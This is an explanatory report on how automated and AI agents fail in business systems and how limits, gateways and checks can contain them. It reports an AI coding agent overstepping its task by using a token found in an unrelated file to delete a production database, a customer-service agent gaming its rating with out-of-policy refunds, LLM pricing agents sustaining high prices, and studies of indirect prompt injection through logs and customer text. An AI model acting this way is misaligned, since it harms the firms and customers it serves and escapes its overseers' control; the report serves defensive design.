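On 25 December 2021, the British arm of the bank Santander paid about 75,000 people and companies twice. They were staff and suppliers of some 2,000 business customers, and the duplicate payments totalled £130 million, or about £1,700 each. Harty (2021), in *Santander accidentally sent people $175 million on Christmas Day*, attributes the duplicates to a scheduling issue and says the second payments came from the bank's own reserves. Santander mentioned only a technical issue in its statement, quoted in CTV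 News' *U.K. bank mistakenly pays out 130M pounds on Christmas Day*.

That is not enough to tell whether a job ran twice, a file arrived twice or something else went wrong. Every duplicate went to a real payee for an amount that a customer had recently approved, so a check on single payments would have passed them all. Santander also had to ask other banks to recover money from their own customers, which the British radio station LBC reported could be difficult.

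Idempotency keys might not have helped, because if a scheduler starts the same payroll job twice and each run creates new keys, the payment system processes the 75,000 duplicates as new requests. The key has to come from something that stays the same in both runs, such as the employer's reference for an employee's December pay. Matching on the payee and amount alone would block genuine payments, because a company may owe a supplier the same sum on two invoices.

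### Wrong and unfamiliar values

A drinks manufacturer's AI system did not recognize the company's cans when they carried holiday labels. According to Bowling (2026), in *Silent AI Failures Are the Risk Your Business Can't See*, the system treated the unfamiliar packaging as an error and ordered hundreds of thousands of extra cans, and nobody noticed until the warehouse was full. The story comes from a CNBC article by Barbara Booth, which Beam AI's *Silent Failure at Scale* dates to 1 March 2026. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* retells it without giving a number of cans. These accounts are short and second-hand, so the scale of the loss and the exact fault remain uncertain.

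A simple design error could produce this result. Suppose a stock system orders the difference between a target and the number of items it counts:

order = target − count

Suppose a store is meant to stock 500 kettles and has 480, so the system should order 20. If a new label stops the system from recognizing the kettles, it records zero and orders 500. The same error across 200 such stores adds up to 96,000 unneeded kettles. Each order is within the normal range for an empty store, so payment and delivery go through.

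The system needs separate values for "none" and "unknown". A missing-value rule specifies what the bot does when a value is unknown. For example, the bot might use the last good count for up to a day, skip the order, or ask an employee to check the shelf. Firms should write these rules before they connect an agent, because the agent may otherwise make up a value. In an interview with NABCA, an association of American alcohol regulators, the advisory firm ITRG warned that language models may fill gaps in incomplete data with content that sounds correct. A rule to skip damaged records would have prevented the accounting agent's $50,000 loop.

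A range check rejects values that can't be right. A refund must be more than zero and no more than the customer paid, which stops the $2,400 refund for a $24 kettle. A stock count can't exceed the store's capacity. The check can also compare a value with the previous one. If a store sells about 20 kettles a day, a fall from 480 to zero in an hour suggests the count is wrong. A rule that DynamoDB's main address must always list at least one machine would have flagged the empty entry as a mistake.

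Plausible errors pass these checks. In September 2025 Starbucks gave its North American cafés an app that counted milk and syrup when employees pointed a tablet at the shelves. Engadget's *Starbucks abandons its AI inventory tool after only nine months* cites Reuters' finding that the app often confused similar milks or missed items. In the company's own promotional video, the app missed a bottle of peppermint syrup. Maruccia's *Starbucks tried using AI to count syrup bottles* reports that Starbucks confirmed it had retired the tool and said it wanted to standardize counting. A count of 10 bottles would pass a range check even if the shelf held 11. A store could find such errors only by counting some shelves by hand and comparing the results.

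Software that copes with a missing response can still fail when it receives a wrong one. During the DynamoDB outage, customers could not open support cases with AWS, although the support system had moved to another region as planned. AWS had designed the system to bypass an account database if the database didn't respond. But the database returned invalid responses, which caused the support system to block legitimate customers.

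When a value fails a check, the bot should hold that action and let the others continue. If many values fail at once, it should stop, since a new label or a broken sensor probably affects every item it reads. Held actions take up clerks' time. If the checks wrongly flag 1 per cent of 20,000 daily refunds, clerks have 200 cases a day to review, which takes ten hours at three minutes each. The retailer can manage that, but at 10 per cent it would need 12 or 13 clerks just to review the false alarms.

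Referring a case to a person helps only if the person has better information than the bot. A clerk who checks a doubtful price against the same out-of-date database the bot used will confirm it. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week, one of which blocked checkout for many customers. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon said only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had acted on inaccurate information.

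### Instructions hidden in data

Outsiders plant some wrong data on purpose. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one text and cannot reliably tell them apart, so an outsider who writes something an agent later reads may be able to direct the agent. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and *NetInjectBench* (2026) lists documents, web pages, support tickets, logs and tool output among the places where it can occur. For a refund agent, the obvious places are the customer's message and product reviews.

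Logs are less safe than they seem, because the software that writes them often includes text that a user typed. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (2025), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested agents that read logs to diagnose and repair faults in computer systems. They ran 180 trials with two kinds of agent, two OpenAI models and three sample applications. Without a defence, manipulated logs led the agent to the harmful repair the attacker wanted in 90 per cent of trials.

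The researchers then used their software to keep outsiders' text from the agent. Before the agent starts work, the software identifies which parts of each record an outsider could influence. When the agent asks for a record, the software replaces those parts with neutral labels such as "User#12", but human staff can still see the original. When the researchers repeated the trials, none of the attacks succeeded.

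This defence suits computer operations because the records have a fixed structure and the agent rarely needs what users typed. It fails if the setup misses a place where outsiders can write, and it doesn't stop attacks that come by other routes, such as a malicious tool. A retailer could apply it to the names and addresses that a refund agent handles, but the agent still has to read the customer's description of the fault, so the retailer can't remove all outside text.

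The newer of the two models in the operations study resisted attacks somewhat better, but *INFUSE* (2026), which ran 41,824 attacks on 19 models, concluded that capability alone does not make an agent robust. Agents seldom refused openly, and filters built for chatbots worked poorly on text hidden in an agent's data. The best single defence was to strengthen the agent's own instructions, though the effect on its ordinary work varied between models.

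Defences that look for commands can miss false facts. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) counts planted text as an attack if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. A customer may explain why she returned a kettle, for example, but only the warehouse can confirm that it arrived. In tests of five models on 90 cases, software that detects and removes suspicious text cut the success rate of attacks on the agent's goal to 2.4 per cent. The rate was still 9.5 per cent for attacks that planted false observations and 12.1 per cent for those that misrepresented the current state.

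Limiting which tools the agent could use made little difference. Attacks succeeded in 15.4 per cent of cases with this limit and 17.0 per cent without it, because the agent generally used the right tools with the wrong values. For example, a refund agent might use the correct tool to pay for a kettle that the customer hasn't returned. The retailer can prevent this by having its software check the warehouse scan for the kettle's arrival, take the price from the order record, and refuse the refund if either is missing, whatever the customer claims.

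A low success rate gives limited protection when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 9.5 per cent chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is about 86 per cent. At 2.4 per cent per attempt, it is still 38 per cent. The real chance is probably lower, because these rates average easy targets with nearly impossible ones. However, a bot that answers thousands of messages a day gives an attacker plenty of attempts.

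Outsiders can also distort totals without misleading the agent in any single case. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) considers an agent that chooses software based on other users' reports of what worked, some of which an attacker has falsified. It recommends comparing the events that programs sent with those that arrived, and checking whether a single source accounts for most of the results, such as 90 per cent of a tool's reported failures. A retailer could apply the second check to damage claims before its bot stops ordering a product. An attacker with many accounts could still evade this check by spreading false claims across them.

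## Decisions that change the data the bot reads next

A bot's own actions can distort its data through feedback, in which the result of an action becomes an input to a later decision. When a pricing bot cuts the price of a kettle, sales rise, and the next day the bot treats the higher sales as a sign of demand. Stock levels, review scores and competitors' prices can respond in the same way.

Some feedback is useful. A reorder bot buys kettles when stock is low and stops when deliveries have filled the shelf, so it depends on seeing the results of its own orders. The danger depends on how much of a disturbance comes back. If each round multiplies it by *g*, then after *n* rounds:

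disturbance = starting disturbance × *g*ⁿ

The disturbance dies out if *g* is between −1 and 1, and grows if it is outside that range. If *g* is negative, the disturbance changes direction every round.

### The $23.7 million book

In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes how he tracked the prices of the two new copies and worked out the rules behind them.

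Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a price doubles in about three rounds. By the end of the second day, bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57. The book peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, within $50 of the price that eight more rounds of the two rules would give. The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed, dropping to $134.97. The table shows the prices the same rules would have produced from there.

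| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $106.23 | $134.97 |
| 1 | $134.75 | $171.21 |
| 2 | $170.91 | $217.16 |
| 3 | $216.79 | $275.46 |
| 10 | $1,145 | $1,455 |
| 30 | $133,100 | $169,100 |

After 51 rounds, or about seven weeks, bordeebook's price would have passed its old peak.

Each rule looked reasonable on its own. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to slightly undercut every other seller. Eisen's preferred explanation is that bordeebook had no copy, relied on its better ratings to attract buyers, and needed the markup to cover the cost of buying the book elsewhere. Each rule works if the other seller bases its price on something other than its competitor's price, such as what readers will pay.

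A price ceiling in either program would have stopped both prices from climbing. If bordeebook had used a $500 ceiling, its price would have stopped rising in the sixth round, and profnath's would have settled at $499.15. If only profnath had used the ceiling, bordeebook's price would have stopped at $635.29. Neither copy would likely have sold at those prices, but an employee could have found the problem by listing the products stuck at their ceilings.

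Bots that undercut each other need a minimum price. If both sellers had set their prices at 0.9983 times the other's in each round, the prices would have halved every 204 rounds. That would take almost seven months at one round a day, but less than three and a half hours at one round a minute. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research that found automated repricing widespread on Amazon's marketplace, which implies that much of the competition there is between bots.

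### Refunds that earn good reviews

CNBC reported in 2026 that an AI customer-service agent began granting refunds outside its company's policy after one such refund brought a good review. This single anecdote doesn't show how often agents go wrong this way, but it illustrates a feedback loop that a firm can create by giving an agent a poor target.

The model keeps no memory between calls, so a customer's review can affect later refunds only if the firm's software feeds it back, for example through the agent's notes, a score attached to past decisions, or further training. Suppose the retailer scores its refund agent by average customer rating, and customers leave five stars when the agent pays and two when it refuses. Each improper refund then raises the agent's score. If 1,000 of the 20,000 daily requests fall outside the policy and the agent pays them all at $40 each, the improper refunds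 cost $40,000 a day.

A manager who watched only the ratings would think the service was improving while losses grew. The feedback loop could also grow, because customers who hear that the retailer pays late claims may submit more of them.

Adding a second target, such as keeping refunds below 2 per cent of sales, would limit the total, but the agent could meet both targets by paying customers who write reviews and refusing valid claims from those who don't. It's safer to have ordinary software decide eligibility by fixed rules, and to use reviews to judge only what the policy leaves open, such as how clearly the agent explains a refusal. The retailer would then lose some sensible exceptions a clerk might have made, unless it refers those cases to a person.

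### Ordering from delayed stock figures

A reorder bot can cause large swings in stock even when sales are steady, because its orders take time to arrive. Suppose a store sells four kettles a week, keeps 12 on the shelf and receives each order two weeks after placing it. Its bot uses this rule:

order = this week's sales + (12 − stock on the shelf)

In week 1, sales rise to eight a week and stay there. The table compares this rule with one that also counts kettles already on order.

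| Week | Sales | Stock, counting the shelf only | Order | Stock, counting orders too | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 20 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 8 |

In week 2, the bot that counts only the kettles on the shelf finds four and orders more, although the extra ones it ordered in week 1 are already on their way. When everything arrives, it has too many and stops ordering. It repeats this cycle every six weeks as long as sales stay at eight. Its orders swing between 0 and 16, and its supplier may react by varying its own orders even more.

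The better rule uses the inventory position, which *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) defines as the stock on hand plus the stock ordered but not yet received. Each week, the bot orders the number of kettles sold plus any shortfall from a target position of 16, the level before sales rose. Its orders settle after one week, but the shelf then holds eight kettles instead of 12 because more of the 16 are in transit. A manager who wants 12 on the shelf has to raise the target to 20.

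Economists call the growth of these swings from shop to factory the bullwhip effect. It also appears when people place the orders. In a 2006 experiment summarized in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, the swings were smaller but did not disappear when players could see one another's stock.

### Language-model agents in the beer game

Business schools teach the bullwhip effect with the beer game, a simulated supply chain made up of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much to order from the next one up the chain. Players pay for stock they hold and for orders they fill late. They can't talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

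In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language-model agents. They ran each 25-week game 30 times and compared the costs with those of more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. Without special help, agents using GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, had costs 33 per cent lower on average than the student teams. Agents using Qwen-3 4B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, had costs 77 per cent lower. The best arrangement saved about 80 per cent.

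| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on costs across the chain | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

GPT-5 mini's worst game cost more than twice its average, and more than an average student team's game. All 30 games had the same setup, so the differences came from the agents. Even when Long and colleagues held customer demand at four units a week, so that a fixed rule could have ordered four every time, the agents' orders varied from game to game. The variation was slight at the retailer and much larger towards the factory, and it grew as the weeks passed.

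Sampling each decision 10 or even 100 times and taking the most common answer did not remove the problem. Long and colleagues attribute this to mistakes the model makes consistently, such as overreacting to unfilled orders or neglecting stock already on its way. In that case, asking again mostly produces the same mistake, as with the correlated errors of a model that checks its own work.

Giving the agents current customer demand lowered costs for every model, but giving them figures for inventory and goods in transit helped little and often made the swings worse. A firm may therefore do better to calculate the inventory position in ordinary software and give the agent a suggested order than to rely on the agent to combine the figures correctly.

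Training produced the largest improvement, but only when it took account of the whole chain. Long and colleagues trained one version of Qwen-3 4B on experience and costs pooled from all four roles, and its average cost fell by 40 per cent. When they trained a separate model for each role using only that role's costs, the agents did worse than the untrained ones. A retailer that rewards each bot for its own results could have the same problem.

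The experiment is good evidence that agents can beat people on average in this game and still have costly bad runs. It is weaker evidence about a real warehouse, where hundreds of products compete for space and suppliers miss deliveries. In the reported games, demand rose only once, from four units to eight, and the models were small. The students are probably a fair comparison, since earlier research found that experienced managers do about as well as students in the game.

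### Several bots changing one price

Two bots inside one firm can each work as intended and still create a loop that neither would create alone. Suppose a clearance bot cuts the price of kettles because the warehouse is full. Sales rise, and the reorder bot treats the increase as growing demand and buys more kettles. The warehouse stays full, so the clearance bot cuts the price again, and the retailer loses money on each kettle.

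Bots that share a goal can also overshoot it. Suppose the right price is $24 and the current price is $26. One bot would subtract $2 and be done. If two bots read $26 at the same moment and each subtracts $2, the price falls to $22. Each then adds $2, which brings it back to $26. With *k* bots that each correct the whole error, every round multiplies the error by:

*g* = 1 − *k*

With two bots, *g* is −1 and the price swings between $22 and $26 forever. With three, *g* is −2 and the price goes from $26 to $20, then $32, $8 and $56. Testing any one of the bots alone won't reveal the problem, because each works perfectly by itself.

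The fault disappears if each bot sends "set the price to $24" instead of "subtract $2", because carrying out that instruction three times still leaves the price at $24. A version check on the price record would also help by rejecting every change except the first. Neither method would stop bots with different goals from overwriting each other, such as one that sets the price to $22 to clear stock and another that sets it to $26 to protect the profit margin.

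### Pricing agents that avoid price wars

Pricing bots at rival firms can also push prices up without a multiplying rule like the one that drove up the book's price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) set two agents to price competing products in a simulated market for 300 periods. The agents ran on GPT-4, saw both firms' past prices and could not communicate. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating.

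The benchmark is the competitive price, at which neither firm can earn more in a single period by changing its price alone. Under the paper's demand formula, the competitive price is about $1.47 for a product that costs $1 to supply. A single owner of both firms would charge about $1.92.

Fish and colleagues ran 21 pricing games with each of two sets of instructions. One set repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both sets, but they were substantially higher with the first, which brought profits near the monopoly level. A manager who edits a line of a pricing agent's instructions could therefore change its prices without meaning to.

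In this market, an agent's price affects the prices its rival sets next, which the agent then reads. On average, an agent responded to a rival's price cut by charging less for several periods, and to an increase by charging more. Each agent also wrote plans for its next turn. When the researchers replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set higher prices, which suggests that expecting retaliation helped keep prices up.

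This is a legal risk, though a retailer might not see it as a failure because the firms profit at their customers' expense. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an official at the US Justice Department, who said in 2026 that a company has no serious antitrust compliance programme if no one there understands its pricing technology.

The original tests used a model from 2023, but Fish and colleagues report similar results with GPT-5.2. It is less clear how well the effect holds in markets with more than two firms. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that most research on pricing algorithms covers only two firms, while theory and laboratory experiments with people indicate that high prices are harder to sustain with more firms.

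Differences between agents may also affect prices. Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed high when the two firms used different pricing agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that differences in patience undermine high prices, because an agent that cares less about future profit has more to gain from undercutting now. Both can be true if some differences affect prices more than others.

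There is some field evidence on pricing software in general. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a study of German petrol stations in local markets with two competitors, where profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had.

### Limiting the loop, and what it costs

Price floors and ceilings are the simplest remedy, and many commercial pricing tools already offer them. But somebody has to choose the numbers and keep them current. If the wholesale cost of a kettle rises above an old ceiling, the bot sells every kettle at a loss. If the ceiling is generous, prices can stay far too high without reaching it. The firm also has to decide where to enforce the limits, since a bot left to enforce its own limits may ignore them.

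In the beer game, Long and colleagues limited each agent's total spending to twice the total customer demand. With Qwen-3 4B, this cut the highest cost in 30 runs by 45 per cent and the standard deviation from 26 to 12 per cent of the average. The effect on average cost is less certain, because the paper gives a saving of 3 per cent in one place and 22 per cent in another. The researchers knew the demand when they set the limit, but a retailer would have to forecast it. The researchers warn that a limit set too low could stop an agent from responding to a real increase in demand.

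A company can limit how fast a price changes without knowing the right price. If bordeebook could have raised its price by only 5 per cent a day, the price would have taken about two weeks to double instead of three days. Staff would have had more time to notice, but the price would have kept rising. The limit must also apply to a period and not just to each change, because a bot that may add 5 per cent every minute can multiply a price by almost 19 in an hour. A limit also slows the response to real events. If a supplier's cost rises by 30 per cent overnight, a bot limited to 5 per cent a day needs six days to raise its price as much.

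The reorder bot could instead order only half of the shortfall each week. Its orders would then peak at 12 kettles instead of 16 and never fall below seven, and the swings would die out. But the shelf would take longer to refill, holding six kettles in week 3 instead of eight.

The bot could also wait for one correction to take effect before making the next. An order takes two weeks to arrive, so the bot could correct its stock in weeks 1, 3 and 5 and otherwise order only what it has sold. In the kettle example, it would order 12, 8, 12 and then 8 every week, and the shelf would return to 12 kettles in week 5. But if sales rose again in week 2, the bot would not start rebuilding its stock until week 3. A pricing bot would need to wait for shoppers to respond, which may take an hour for a popular kettle and a month for a rare book.

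Inside a firm, giving each quantity one owner prevents bots from overwriting one another. Only the pricing bot could change the kettle's price, and the clearance bot would have to send it a request. The firm would then have to decide how the pricing bot weighs clearing stock against protecting the margin, which it may have avoided doing while each department ran its own bot. A fault in the pricing bot would also affect every request. Rival firms can't use this remedy, since agreeing on one owner for their prices would be price-fixing.

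A firm can estimate how much of a change its bot caused by excluding some stores or products from the bot's decisions. Suppose the retailer randomly chooses 10 of its 200 stores and keeps their kettles at the ordinary price. If stores with the clearance bot sell 30 kettles a day each and the excluded stores sell 20, the discount probably caused the other 10 sales. The reorder bot should plan for 20 a day per store once the discount ends.

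The retailer gives up whatever the bot would have earned in those ten stores, which at $100 a day each is $1,000 a day. Ten stores may also sell too few kettles to show a small effect quickly. If shoppers leave the untouched stores for cheaper kettles nearby, the discount raises sales in one group and lowers them in the other, so the comparison exaggerates its effect. Choosing whole towns instead of single stores reduces this problem but leaves fewer separate groups to compare.

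## Limits checked before an action goes through

Price ceilings, range checks and budgets limit losses only if the bot cannot get around them. A retailer could add "never refund more than $50 without approval" to its agent's instructions, and the agent would probably follow the rule most of the time. But the rule goes only to the language model, not to the payment service, so the service will issue a $2,400 refund if the agent requests one.

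The limit is more reliable when it is enforced by the service that carries out the action, or by a gateway, a program that every request must pass through first. Ordinary software then compares each amount with $50, regardless of what the agent has read or decided. Instructions still help because they reduce the number of bad requests the agent sends.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. According to the AI Incident Database, an agent deleted the production database that PocketOS's customers were using on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The cloud company Railway hosted the database.

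*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) covers a post by PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, about what the agent did. Crane said the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it found its credentials did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, and the deletion took about nine seconds. To delete it, the agent needed a token, a secret code that a program presents instead of a password. Crane says in Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* that the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane said Railway had not warned that the token could also delete volumes.

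Railway's API required no confirmation before deleting the volume. The volume also held PocketOS's backups, so the same call deleted those too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. He wrote that on Saturday people arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings.

Crane asked the agent to explain itself and published its reply, which listed the rules it had broken. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted. The wording of the rule it quoted is more informative. The rule forbade destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking code changes, but did not mention storage volumes. A written instruction leaves the model to decide whether it covers a new situation. Crane wrote, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing," as quoted in The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* (2026), and argued that safeguards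 belong in APIs and infrastructure. He had an incentive to blame his suppliers, and IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* (2026) notes that others did not rule out user error.

Railway accepted part of the criticism. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained that the API had treated the request like one from any script. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the older API route carried them out immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API, as it announced in *Undoable deletes* (2026).

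PocketOS got its data back, despite early reports that the loss was permanent. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of speaking to Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, and ABC News had asked both for comment.

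Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that every Railway token has full powers. Railway's Abdelwahab replied that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, one project or one environment, such as staging, but he conceded that the token creation process did not make this choice clear. Those restrictions control where a program may act. A token for changing the live system's domains would still need access to production, and an agent could use it to delete the production volume unless Railway also restricted which actions the token allowed.

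### Which checks to make, and in what order

A gateway needs separate checks for the action and the object it affects, as well as several other checks. The table shows how they apply to a refund bot and to the PocketOS deletion.

| Check | Refund bot | PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The request carries the key of the refund bot for store 12 | The token belonged to the PocketOS account, not to the agent |
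| Permitted action | This bot may issue refunds but not change prices | A token made for domain changes could delete storage |
| Permitted object | The return belongs to store 12 | A task in staging reached a production volume |
| Value of this action | The refund is at most $50 | Railway's API did not ask whether the volume was in use |
| Total value | The store's refunds stay within an hourly and a daily limit | One deletion did the damage, so a total would not have helped |
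| Reversibility | The retailer can cancel the refund before the money leaves | The website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API allowed none |

The gateway then allows the action, delays it, asks a person to approve it, or refuses it. It should refuse outright when the bot lacks permission, because a clerk who can approve exceptions will eventually approve a bad one. A $70 refund from a permitted bot can go to a clerk for approval. Delay suits actions that are hard to reverse but not urgent.

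Crane wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent can't supply, such as a reply to a text message. Railway chose the 48-hour delay instead because its customers run scripts at night that delete old storage, and those scripts would stop working if a person had to confirm each deletion. The delay protects the data only if somebody notices the deletion in time. For example, a deletion on the Friday evening of a long weekend becomes permanent on Sunday evening.

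Each bot needs its own key, so staff can withdraw one bot's access without locking out a clerk or another bot. The gateway must also be the only way to reach the service. At PocketOS, the agent avoided Railway's newer safeguards by calling an older route with a key it found on a developer's computer. A retailer should keep the payment company's key inside the gateway, where no agent can read it, and give the agents keys that work only at the gateway.

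Abdelwahab recommends a newer connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens, leaves none on disk and offers a fixed set of tools. An agent with only a refund tool can still pay the wrong customer, so his claim that this connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

### Why a $50 limit is not enough

Suppose a replayed data stream leads one store's bot to issue 400 refunds of $49 each. Every refund passes the $50 limit, but together they cost $19,600. At two seconds per refund, the bot issues them all in less than 14 minutes.

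A daily total of $5,000 for the store stops it much sooner:

102 × $49 = $4,998, and 103 × $49 = $5,047

The gateway allows 102 refunds and refuses the 103rd, about three and a half minutes after the run begins. An hourly limit of $1,000 would allow only 20 refunds, worth $980, in the first hour. The bot would need about five hours to reach the daily limit, which gives staff time to notice.

These totals should cover the last hour and the last 24 hours, not the clock hour and the calendar day. If the daily total resets at midnight, a bot that starts a few minutes earlier can pay 102 refunds before midnight and 102 after it, a total of $9,996. The gateway must also check the total and add the new refund in a single step, as with a shared budget for model calls.

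With a limit over any 24 hours, the store can lose at most $5,000 a day, however fast the bot works and however often it errs. A 60-hour fault over a weekend can cost it no more than $15,000. But the retailer has 200 stores, and their limits together allow losses of $1 million a day, so it also needs a limit for the whole firm.

An agent may also respond to a refusal by splitting the request. If the gateway refuses a $60 refund because it exceeds the $50 limit, two refunds of $30 would both pass. If the customer paid $60, capping the total refunded on the return at that price would block a third refund but not the first two. To block the split, the gateway has to apply the $50 limit to the total refunded on each return.

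Pan and Hou, who proposed separate permissions for tools, built checks that show how easily a system can overlook cumulative totals. Their software gives each tool a base risk from 0 (low) to 3 (critical), then adjusts it for the request:

final risk = base risk + adjustments, kept between 0 and 3

A request's risk level rises by one if it affects more than ten records, by one if it contains more than five items, and by one if nobody can undo it. The level falls by one if the request affects a single record and by one if it stays within the caller's own store. A final risk of 2 or more requires approval. For example, a refund tool might have a base risk of 1 and make payments that nobody can undo. One request for 400 refunds within the caller's own store scores 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 3, so a person must approve it. If the agent sends the same refunds one at a time, each scores 1 + 1 − 1 − 1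 = 0, and all 400 go through without approval.

Cumulative limits also miss some errors. The retailer's 20,000 daily requests come to 100 per store, and at $40 each, approving all of them would cost a store $4,000. A $5,000 limit would therefore catch repeated refunds and inflated amounts, but not a faulty rule that makes the bot approve requests it should refuse. If the store normally pays out $3,600, a $3,800 limit might catch the faulty rule, but it would also block valid refunds on many slightly busy days.

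### Preview before execution

A preview lets the gateway check what an action would change before it changes anything. Pan and Hou divide a tool's work into six steps:

1. Search for the records that match a description.
2. Choose between them if several match.
3. Preview the change and its risk.
4. Execute it.
5. Read the record again to verify the result.
6. If a step fails, return an explanation and suggested corrections.

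In one example, an agent wants to open a repair request for "the downtown branch". The search finds two branches, with match scores of 0.85 and 0.72, and the agent picks one. The preview then shows the branch, the employee who would get the job and the estimated priority. For a refund, it would show the customer, the return number and the amount. A preview of the PocketOS deletion could have shown that the volume held the production database and its backups.

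The agent can read a preview and still go ahead. For risky actions, Pan and Hou's software saves the exact request and suspends it until a person approves it, while the agent works on something else. Saving the request prevents the agent from changing the amount after approval. The customer's record can still change while the request waits, so the gateway should repeat its version check before it pays.

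Railway's website collects changes to a project, shows the customer what will differ, and applies none of them until the customer confirms.

Pan and Hou tested their design on 50 tasks in the work-order system they had built it for. They used one model, MiniMax-M2.7, and compared the design with conventional APIs.

| Measure | Conventional APIs | Pan and Hou's design |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 32 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
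| Tasks with invented or wrong identifiers | 14 | 2 |
| Tasks that needed human help | 11 | 3 |
| Average time | 3.1 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| Average tokens | 1,840 | 2,520 |

The design helped this model complete these tasks. Much of the gain probably came from the search step, since an agent that can write "downtown branch" has less need to supply an identifier. Pan and Hou changed the search, replies, error messages and previews all at once, so the test cannot isolate the effect of previews. Only 25 of their 85 tools support a preview. The test also measured completed tasks, not losses prevented, and a stronger model might have made fewer mistakes with the conventional APIs. Later in the paper, Pan and Hou write that the design saves 1.3 seconds and 680 tokens per task, which contradicts the averages in the table.

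Pan and Hou also report that, over four weeks of real use, their checks wrongly sent 1.8 per cent of requests to change something (23 of 1,247) for approval. They do not report how many harmful requests the checks let through, so the low number of false alarms could come from accurate checks or lenient ones.

### The Market Access Rule

Since 2011, US stockbrokers that trade directly on an exchange, or let customers do so through them, have had a legal duty to check orders in advance. The duty comes from Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010 and later used to penalize Knight Capital. The rule is meant to systematically limit the financial exposure that market access creates, according to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010).

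The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker's controls to reject any order that would push the total for a customer, or for the broker as a whole, past a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders that appear to be mistakes because the price or size is unreasonable or the order looks like a duplicate. The broker can test size and price one order at a time or over a short period. Only approved people and accounts may use the trading systems, and surveillance staff must receive a report immediately after each trade.

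The broker must keep these financial controls under its own "direct and exclusive control" rather than leave them to the customer whose orders they limit. At least once a year, it must review whether the controls work and document the review, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

Under the rule, each broker sets its own thresholds and must show that they are reasonable. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, lists ways firms get this wrong. Some set thresholds too high for their kind of business. Some check each trading system separately and never add up one customer's activity across all of them. Others raise a limit for a day and fail to lower it, or exempt certain types of order from the price check. FINRA does not say how common each failure is, but the list shows that a firm can have the required controls and still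 leave gaps.

FINRA also distinguishes hard blocks, which stop an order, from soft blocks, which hold it until an employee reviews and releases it. In the firms whose practice it recommends, employees record why they released each order, and a supervisor separately checks those reasons. Firms also test that hard blocks trigger at the threshold.

### From share orders to refunds and stock

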